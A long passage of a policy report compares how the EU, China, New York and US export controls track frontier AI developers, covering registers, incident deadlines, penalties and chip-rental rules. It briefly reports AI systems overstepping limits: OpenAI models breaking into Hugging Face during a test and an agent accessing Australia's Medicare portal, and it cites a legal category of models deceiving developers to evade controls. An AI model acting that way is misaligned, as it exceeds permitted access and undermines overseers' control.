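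In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. No fine or market ban under the rules for general-purpose models seems to have become public by early December, which is not surprising after four months.

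The AI Office depends on outside information to find breaches. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. A regulator that relies on such posts would miss any incident that a developer did not disclose.

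The AI Office opened several reporting channels in August, but some are more useful than others for finding a model that its developer hasn't notified. The public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, but only under Articles 53 to 55, and the duty to notify is in Article 52. The whistleblower tool is probably the most useful channel, because it lets employees and contractors report anonymously, and few people other than the engineers who worked on a training run would know that it passed 10^25 FLOP.

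### Approval and self-declaration compared

| | China's generative AI filing | EU notification of large models |
|---|---|---|
| Who must come forward | Public services that could influence opinion | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| When | Before launch | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or knowing the model will |
| First check | Company's tests, then official review | Developer's own calculation and tests |
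| Strongest sanction | Removal from the Chinese market | Removal from the EU market; fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| Main cost to the developer | Waiting for approval, and controls on content | Continuing safety work |

China's system probably covers well-known chatbots better, because officials, rivals and app stores can see when a popular service has no filing number. The EU's system covers dangerous capabilities better on paper, because it applies before release and to the model rather than the app. However, its coverage of internal models is incomplete. The Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal work essential to a product or service for others. A model used only for the company's own research may fall outside that definition.

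The main weakness of self-declaration is that it is hard to check. Nobody can tell from a chatbot's answers exactly how many operations its training took. Researchers can estimate the figure from the model's size and the amount of training data, but developers increasingly keep both secret, and near a threshold, an error of a factor of two can put a model on the wrong side. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other campaigners argued that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

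The AI Office had over 140 staff in 2026, including more than 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports them. If 40 models passed the threshold, the safety unit would have about one person per model. That might be enough to read documents and investigate a few suspicious cases, but not to repeat every developer's tests. The EU could concentrate on the five or ten most capable models, which is easier with a short list than with China's 1,245 services.

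Official review before launch is not necessarily more thorough. The CAC completed 133 filings under its national procedure in two months, or roughly three every working day, not counting any that failed. Officials working at that rate must rely largely on the applicant's own tests. They also judge a service at one point in time, although companies keep changing their models after launch.

Approval burdens developers mainly by delaying releases. If a new model leads its market for ten months before a better one replaces it, a two-month wait uses up a fifth of that time, and a wait as long as Apple's could use up all of it. Large companies can plan around delays more easily than small ones, which may be why so many small companies build on models that others have already filed. A European notification is a very small burden in itself and doesn't delay a release. The safety work that comes with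 systemic-risk status is a much larger burden, and it gives a developer near the threshold a reason to estimate its compute on the low side.

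## The United States: from a cancelled federal reporting rule to New York's register of AI developers

The United States had a reporting duty for large AI models before the EU's took effect. It lasted less than 15 months because it came from an executive order, which the next president cancelled. Congress has not replaced it. New York State has acted on its own, and from 1 January 2027 the largest AI developers will have to register with a new state office.

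### The 2023 order and the rule that never took effect

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on large models and on large computing clusters, which are groups of closely linked chips in one data centre. A company had to report if it was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The company had to describe its training plans, protection against theft and safety test results.

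Owners had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 FLOP per second. Running at that speed, a cluster would take just under 12 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, the amount of training computation that made a model reportable. Real training might achieve 40% of the theoretical speed, in which case it would take 29 days.

Officials could therefore have used the cluster reports to check the reports on model training. If a cloud company reported a huge new cluster and nobody reported training a model on it, officials would have known where to ask questions. The check would have been weaker where the same company owned the cluster and trained the model, because it could have failed to report either.

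Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries that matter for defence. Wilfully ignoring such a survey can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for an AI company, but the risk of prison would presumably matter more to its executives. By the end of January 2024, the Commerce Department had begun to demand reports, according to the White House.

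In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent system. Every quarter, a company would tell BIS whether it had trained a model or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Without the six-month look-ahead, a 60-day training run could start and finish between two reports. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, so a very small team could have read everything they sent.

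BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposal went no further. The government did not publish how many reports it had received, so outsiders can't tell how many companies complied. A later president could restart the surveys under the Defense Production Act, which is still law, but companies would know that the next president could cancel the surveys again.

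The federal government now relies mostly on requests. According to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*, Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking, but not requiring, leading developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests. Agencies would get up to 30 days to test a model before its release outside the government.

### Who has to file in New York

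New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

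The rewrite brought the Act closer to a California law. It dropped the 2025 bill's ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum fines to a tenth, but it also added a register and an office to run it.

A company has to register if it is a "large frontier developer", meaning that it has trained, or started to train, a frontier model using more than 10^26 FLOP, and that it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The FLOP total includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer that starts with a model trained using 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of its own training exceeds the threshold.

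The Act covers any frontier model that someone develops, deploys or operates in New York, even partly, wherever the company has its headquarters. Selling access to New Yorkers is enough, which matters because few developers are likely to train models in the state. In July 2026 Hochul halted the construction of large data centres there for a year, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. A model that a company trains in Texas and uses only inside its Texas offices seems to fall outside the Act.

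The revenue floor also excludes some developers that could be dangerous. A start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors, spend it on a huge training run and earn almost nothing. It would have to publish a basic report when it released the model and report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to register. The Act's penalties section covers only large frontier developers, so the start-up would face no stated fine for neglecting those two duties.

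Universities in New York are exempt when they do academic research on AI. Empire AI, a computing consortium that the state partly funds, is also exempt.

### What goes on the register

The disclosure statement that a developer must file is short. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* reproduces the requirements:

- the company's names, its main address and its offices in New York
- its significant owners
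- three people whom officials can contact

A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so at any point in the previous five years. A listed company has to name only owners of 50% or more, so most would name nobody. Federal securities law already requires people to disclose a holding above 5% in a listed company, so the practical difference is smaller.

The company must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the information changes materially. It must also pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. The office will publish the names of the companies that have filed, but not their contacts' details.

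New York's law doesn't require developers to list their models, training runs, compute or data centres, so the result will be a register of companies. As the law stands, a company could double its computing power without having to update its entry. Under Biden's order, officials would have learned where the largest clusters were and what developers planned to train on them. New York's office could ask for some of this information later, because it can add questions to its form and has a general power to write rules.

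Other duties give the state some information about models. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Every three months they must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This goes further than China's filing system, which doesn't cover internal models.

### A ban on operating without a filing

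Section 1428 is worded like a licensing law. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its fee.

However, the Act gives the office no stated power to refuse, attach conditions to, suspend or withdraw a statement. An official who thinks a company's safety work is terrible still has to accept a complete and accurate form. The office could probably treat a form with missing answers as not filed, but that would only be a check on completeness. By the test in this report's first section, New York has created a registration system rather than a licensing system.

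The wording could still matter in court, because a company that operates without a filing is acting illegally, and New York's attorney general has a general power to ask a court to stop persistently illegal business. A judge might therefore order an unregistered developer to stop offering its model until it files. This is an inference from general law, and no court can have tested it because the Act hasn't taken effect.

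The daily penalty clause also has a small drafting problem. It refers to a "large frontier model", but the Act defines only a "frontier model" and a "large frontier developer". The intention is obvious, but a company could argue about the wording to delay a case.

### What staying off the register would cost

| Breach by a large developer | Maximum penalty | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Not filing a statement, or not correcting false information in it | $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed | The new office, after a hearing |
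| Not publishing or sending a required document, misleading the public about catastrophic risk, not reporting an incident, or breaking its own safety framework | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The attorney general, through a civil case |

A company that stayed off the register for a whole year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties. That is 0.07% of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which a company must register, and a much smaller share of the best-known developers' revenue.

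The fee could easily be larger than the penalty. The state budget includes $10.4 million for the Act, according to Finance.ua. If the office recovered that amount equally from eight companies, each would pay $1.3 million. An unregistered company caught after a year would owe that fee plus $365,000 in daily penalties, or $1.665 million in total. By the inequality in the first section, registering would be cheaper only if an unregistered company's chance of having to pay was above 78%. The number of companies and how the office will divide the cost are still unknown.

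The attorney general's penalties change the total considerably. A company hiding from the office would presumably also fail to send its quarterly risk summaries. If it missed four and a court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three, or $10 million in total. The missing disclosure statement might also count as a required document that the company failed to send. A court would set the actual amount according to the severity of the breach.

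Even $10 million is not much for a company that spends billions on chips, so reputation is probably a stronger reason to register. Only a handful of companies meet both thresholds, and anyone who follows AI could name most of them, so a journalist would quickly notice if one were missing from the register. A developer that wants to sell to hospitals, banks or government departments would also have to explain why it had not completed a form that takes an afternoon.

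The office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department could ask those firms whether their AI suppliers had registered, much as Chinese app stores can ask for a filing number. The Act doesn't require this, but it would take little effort and would hurt an unregistered developer far more than a fine of $1,000 a day.

New York's register should include nearly all the companies it applies to, because they are few and conspicuous. Checking what they report will be harder. The Act doesn't give the office a stated power to enter a data centre or inspect training records, so the office has no obvious way to challenge a company that says it trained its largest model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

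### A small office with help from outside

Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company, became the first full-time employee of the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in September 2026. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, staff from the financial regulator were already working on the Act, and more full-time staff were due to join. The state has not announced how large the office will be.

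DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. The Paypers reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must register by 1 January 2027, and that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against those that don't. No public count of registrations seemed to exist by early December, but that is not yet a concern because companies often wait until the deadline to file. The first real test will be whether the published list matches the companies outsiders expect to see on it.

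On the same day, Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University, where about 80 researchers will test AI systems. The centre will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, which would be hard for a small office to do alone. Its researchers will use Empire AI's computers, backed by about $340 million of public money and $160 million of private money (Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026)). But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly (Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*), so it will be much better at catching exaggerated claims about released models than at learning about unreleased ones.

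The attorney general, Letitia James, enforces the larger penalties. On 17 November she announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to lead this work. It appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted entirely to AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Ten days after the announcement, the unit was still recruiting lawyers.

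James has also asked AI workers to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal (Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*). Like the EU's whistleblower tool, the portal may be the most likely way for officials to learn of a false statement about compute.

### Seventy-two hours from what?

A developer must tell DIGIT about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer concludes that an incident has happened or when it knows enough to reasonably believe so, whichever comes first. An open investigation doesn't extend the deadline, but the developer can file what it knows and correct the report later. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

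In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the government on 10 September, at least ten days later. A 72-hour deadline would have passed by 3 September at the latest. OpenAI would have met the 15-day deadline in California's law only if it had learned of the access on 26 August or later.

New York's rule was not yet in force, so OpenAI didn't break it. It probably wouldn't have broken it in 2027 either, because the Act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. According to the New York State Senate's text of the Act, theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The last category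 is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

An agent that strays into a government health portal and harms nobody seems to fit none of these. Probably neither does July's break-in at Hugging Face, unless investigators found that the models had deceived OpenAI in the relevant way. The very short deadline therefore applies to very few events. British fertility clinics have to report much milder incidents, including near misses, and the regulator learns a lot from them.

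The quarterly summaries could fill part of the gap, but an assessment that a company made in the first week of January might not reach officials until the end of April. DIGIT's parent department wants the summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents, although DIGIT doesn't have to review these reports.

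Outsiders will see little of this reporting, because incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from freedom of information requests, and DIGIT's first annual report, with anonymised totals, isn't due until 2028. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a company has reported nothing.

### California, Illinois and the question of auditors

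California's disclosure law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as New York's law and defines catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also protects whistleblowers. Because it has no register of developers, California's officials have to work out who should be publishing these documents. That is easy enough today, with so few companies, but it would get harder if the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run fell enough for dozens of firms to afford one.

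Illinois's law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and, unlike the laws in the other two states, requires independent audits of whether developers comply with their safety commitments. Such audits address the weakest part of New York's scheme, because an auditor working inside a company can compare its published framework with what its engineers do.

Audits raise the question of who checks the auditors, since developers normally choose and pay them. If eight developers each needed two audits a year, the whole market would be only 16 audits, and an auditor that lost one client for being strict would lose access to an eighth of it. That would give auditors a strong reason to be lenient.

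California bills have proposed both registration and licensing. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, so the state would know who they were. The agency would also have taken complaints about them, including from employees. An early version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Designation is closer to a licence than enrolment is, because the state can choose which bodies to designate and can revoke their status.

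A draft federal law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, goes furthest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026. It would require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). Licensing auditors seems worth the extra trouble, because an auditor would have more to fear from a government that could bar it from all audits than from one annoyed client. Officials could also exclude a bad auditor without deciding which models may be released.

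### Bills in Congress

The House draft would let officials fine a developer up to $1 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, which is a thousand times New York's penalty for failing to register and 73% of the same $500 million revenue floor. The draft would also give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years, about ten times as much per year as New York has budgeted.

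In return, for three years states could not regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. The freeze would probably suspend much of the RAISE Act, including the register. The federal audits and disclosure duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Despite Trahan's support, House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

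A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed a month later. Restrepo (2026) suggested in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier models. Neither chamber appears to have passed it, and it faces the same January 2027 deadline as the DNA screening bills.

Senators have discussed a stronger power, which would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the proposal. Companies could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court. The negotiators also wanted developers to have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophes. In mid-September they had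 published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

This would in effect be a licence if developers had to wait for an answer before every release, and a veto if they could release a model unless officials objected. The report doesn't specify which. Officials can't block a release they don't know about, so in either case the bill would need a notification duty similar to the one Trump revoked. It would also need to cover models that developers use only internally.

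Like the House draft, the Senate version would override state AI laws. Trump has tried to do this without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered that a task force be set up to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with rules he considered too strict. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast.

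### The case for one national rule, and the case for fifty

The usual argument for federal rules is that differing state laws waste companies' time. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investor Andreessen Horowitz have asked for national standards (Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025)). A White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy", and that conflicting laws would weaken the country's lead in AI.

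This argument has some merit, but less than the companies suggest. If one state allows 72 hours for a report and another allows 15 days, a developer can meet the shorter deadline. New York also lets its office accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, as long as the company sends a copy. Real conflict would arise if one state required something that another banned, or if several states each demanded their own audit. So far the three main state laws are similar enough that Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard.

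The better argument for federal rules is that federal agencies have information and powers that states lack. They have classified information about weapons and hostile hackers, they already control exports of advanced chips, and they can require reports from a data centre in any state. New York can't do much about a model that a company trains and uses elsewhere, and its $10.4 million budget for this work has to cover computer systems as well as staff.

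The main argument for state rules is that they already exist. In late 2025 a bipartisan group of attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia warned Congress of "disastrous consequences" if it blocked state laws and left AI unregulated. Public Citizen, a consumer group, criticised the House draft for leaving oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. The revocation of Biden's order supports these critics' concern. When a federal rule replaces state laws, there is no backup if the rule is revoked or if the staff who run it are laid off, as happened at the CDC's fertility register.

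State rules can be weakened under pressure. New York softened its Act this way before it took effect, and could do so again. But a company that persuades one governor still has to deal with the others. Thirteen new attorneys general also take office in January 2027, and some of them campaigned on AI safety.

The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections has made a federal law more likely. According to Crowell & Moring, the new majorities in Congress have promised to act on AI. A national register with inspectors and serious penalties would be better than New York's list of company names. But if Congress suspends the state laws on the day it passes its own, nobody could be required to report anything for a year or more while federal officials write their rules. Congress could avoid this by leaving the state duties in force until the federal system is running.

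## Export licences for AI chips and checks on who uses them

An AI developer that understates its training compute on a form still needs thousands of advanced chips to train a very large model. American companies, mainly Nvidia and AMD, design most of those chips, so the United States can influence who gets them abroad. It does this through export licences from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also drafted the abandoned federal reporting rule.

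### Which shipments need a licence

BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Where the chips are going | When a licence is needed | How BIS decides |
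|---|---|---|
| China or Macau, TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Always | Case by case, if the exporter certifies a list of conditions |
| China or Macau, more powerful chips | Always | Presumption of denial |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Since 19 November 2026, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States | Case by case |
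| A foreign data centre that rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Since 19 November 2026 | Case by case |

The first row comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Until then, the bureau had presumed it would refuse licences to export the H200 to China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that supporters of looser controls argue that sales keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers, while critics reply that the sales fill gaps in China's own chip industry. At a House hearing in January, the former security official Matt Pottinger said the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. The White House's top technology adviser defended them (The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia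 H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026)).

### What the exporter has to certify

The exporter, not the buyer, applies for the licence. To sell H200s to China, it must show that the sales won't delay American orders. The total processing power of the H200s it sends to China can't exceed half that of the H200s it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated in its application.

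The exporter must also certify that the chips are not for a military user or a weapons programme. It must describe the buyer's physical security and know-your-customer checks, and list the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out its computing power must agree not to pass models trained on the chips to anyone the application didn't name, unless BIS approves.

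Unlike a chip's speed, a promise about who will log in to use it next year can't be tested in a laboratory. The exporter depends largely on the buyer for this information, and both want the sale to go ahead. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says that every Nvidia and AMD application it examined listed the risk of diversion as "low", according to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). If every applicant gives the same rating, the rating can't help officials decide which applications to investigate.

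### Checks after delivery

BIS says it will routinely confirm the exporter's claims by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. One established method is to send an officer to the buyer's site, where checking a sample of the chips can be enough. If 5% of the chips were missing, checking the serial numbers of 60 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, provided that the officer chose the sample and the owner couldn't swap chips during the visit.

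Inspectors need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit sites in China. Even during a visit, they can't easily detect a breach of the conditions on remote use, because a chip looks the same whether a permitted or a banned customer is using it.

BIS has few people for this work. In 2023 only one export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, and it is unclear how many do now. At a House hearing in February 2026, Assistant Secretary Peters of BIS discussed recent penalties and the need for more funding (Govly's *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026)).

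The civil penalty for breaking the export rules can reach twice the value of the transaction, and deliberate offenders face up to 20 years in prison. In 2025 Cadence Design Systems agreed to plead guilty and pay about $140 million over sales of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university. If a smuggler buys chips for $100 million and resells them for $130 million, a penalty of $200 million would outweigh the $30 million gain if the chance of paying it was above 15%. Unlike a large American company, though, a foreign shell company often can't pay such a penalty.

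### 880,000 approved, none shipped by May

BIS normally keeps licensing records confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish some records covering December 2025 to 11 May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers, and BIS approved 879,868, or about 26%.

None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some licensed chips evidently shipped later, because Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from licensed sales to China (dpa-AFX, *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China*, 2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

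A similar release in 2021 also showed why approvals are a poor measure of deliveries. The Commerce Department had approved licences worth more than $100 billion for suppliers of two blacklisted Chinese companies, Huawei and SMIC, but it called the figures an "arbitrary snapshot" and said that exporters used only about half of all licences (Asia Times' *Huawei, SMIC suppliers net billions in US tech licenses* (2021)). To learn how much computing power China has gained, officials would need delivery records and a way to check that the chips stayed where they were delivered.

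The choice of buyers drew more criticism than the total. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are now on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, but the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June 2026, after BIS had approved the chips. The criticism is therefore strongest for Tencent, which was already listed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, doubted "whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

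The Pentagon's list is separate from BIS's blacklist and doesn't automatically block a licence. The Commerce Department does not seem to have explained publicly why it accepted these buyers. Nvidia replied that the licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" (The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026)).

### Megaspeed: what officials suspect and what they have established

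Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. American officials suspect Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China. Nobody has proved this in court, and no criminal charge against the company seems to have become public by early December 2026. Megaspeed says it obeys American export controls.

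The outline of the investigation is better established, because the Commerce and Justice departments described it in a joint statement. They opened the case in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal investigation (Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026)).

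The reason for the transfer is disputed. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents had worked on the case for months before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case was transferred afterwards, in late 2025. The timing doesn't prove that Nvidia caused the transfer. A Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure, and it is normal for the Justice Department to lead a criminal case. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department.

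On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive goods under American export controls. The department will refuse their licence applications by default. One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)). A listing is a trade measure and does not establish that a company committed a crime.

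The government listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. A prosecutor may want to avoid alerting a suspect, but during those months other suppliers had no listing to warn them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and members of both parties in Congress criticised the delay.

The listing may also add little. McGuire says it lacks the Footnote 4 designation, which extends an Entity List entry to more goods made abroad with American technology. He expects almost no effect because most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. However, Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that Megaspeed now faces a presumption of denial. On that reading, the omission matters mainly for weaker chips.

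### Renting a chip instead of buying it

A Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced chip could often rent time on one in Malaysia or Singapore. The chip stayed there while the customer sent data in and took a trained model out. BIS had advised cloud companies that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider didn't ship anything to the user. Southeast Asian countries became leading importers of AI chips, partly to serve this demand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

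The government had tried several times to make someone check these customers:

- In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal does not seem to have become a final rule.
- In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule created a worldwide licensing system with advance approval for trusted data-centre operators. The largest approved operators would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries (Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025)). The Trump administration never enforced it.
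- A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would have given BIS explicit power over remote use of chips. BIS supported it, but Congress did not pass it.
- The January 2026 rule made H200 exporters describe their Chinese buyers' customer checks, but left data centres in other countries alone.

The Bureau of Industry and Security made public an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in China or the other countries on an American arms-embargo list. Subsidiaries of those companies count too.

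Twelve million TPP is the combined processing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, these chips would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for notifying a model, and more than ten years to reach New York's threshold of 10^26. The limit therefore covers rentals much smaller than a frontier training run would need. It seems to apply to the combined rentals of a data centre's restricted customers, so ten Chinese companies renting 100 chips each would exceed it.

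BIS adds connected sites together, so a data centre can't avoid the limit by dividing the work between them. But if a Chinese company rented 700 chips at each of five unconnected data centres, every operator could truthfully report that it was under the limit. Belgian fertility clinics had the same problem with a shared donor. Splitting the chips this way would make it hard to train one large model but would interfere much less with running many copies of a finished one.

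### Checking the customer's customer

The interim rule requires exporters to collect records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls each one. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The exporter must also watch for a customer with no Chinese owner that is training a model for a Chinese company.

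If a data centre starts renting too much computing power to Chinese companies after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it played no part in importing them. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that expects to need the next generation of Nvidia chips has a strong reason to comply.

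The rule has two large exceptions. First, a data centre can rent out any amount of computing power for systems that only recommend products or content, as long as the exporter reports it to BIS. Operators often can't see what customers' servers are doing, so a shopping company that secretly trained a language model on the same chips could be hard to catch. Second, the rule covers data centres abroad, so it doesn't appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have required the American cloud company to identify that customer.

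Exports to American-owned data centres in the five Southeast Asian and Latin American countries don't need a licence under the new country rule, but suppliers must report them every month. Each report must give the product, quantity, date, destination and parties, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If the American and Malaysian governments shared their figures, each could check its own against the other's.

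The rule already seems to have affected some deals. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips. But companies may challenge the rule in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to expand its powers, apparently because it thought it needed the bill, but then issued the rule without it.

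BIS also claims that its 2023 rules already covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including a company that would remotely use more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes such claims about past deals as "contestable". A company that relied on the earlier advice now has to choose between reporting a deal it may think was legal and risking an investigation.

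### Asking a chip where it is

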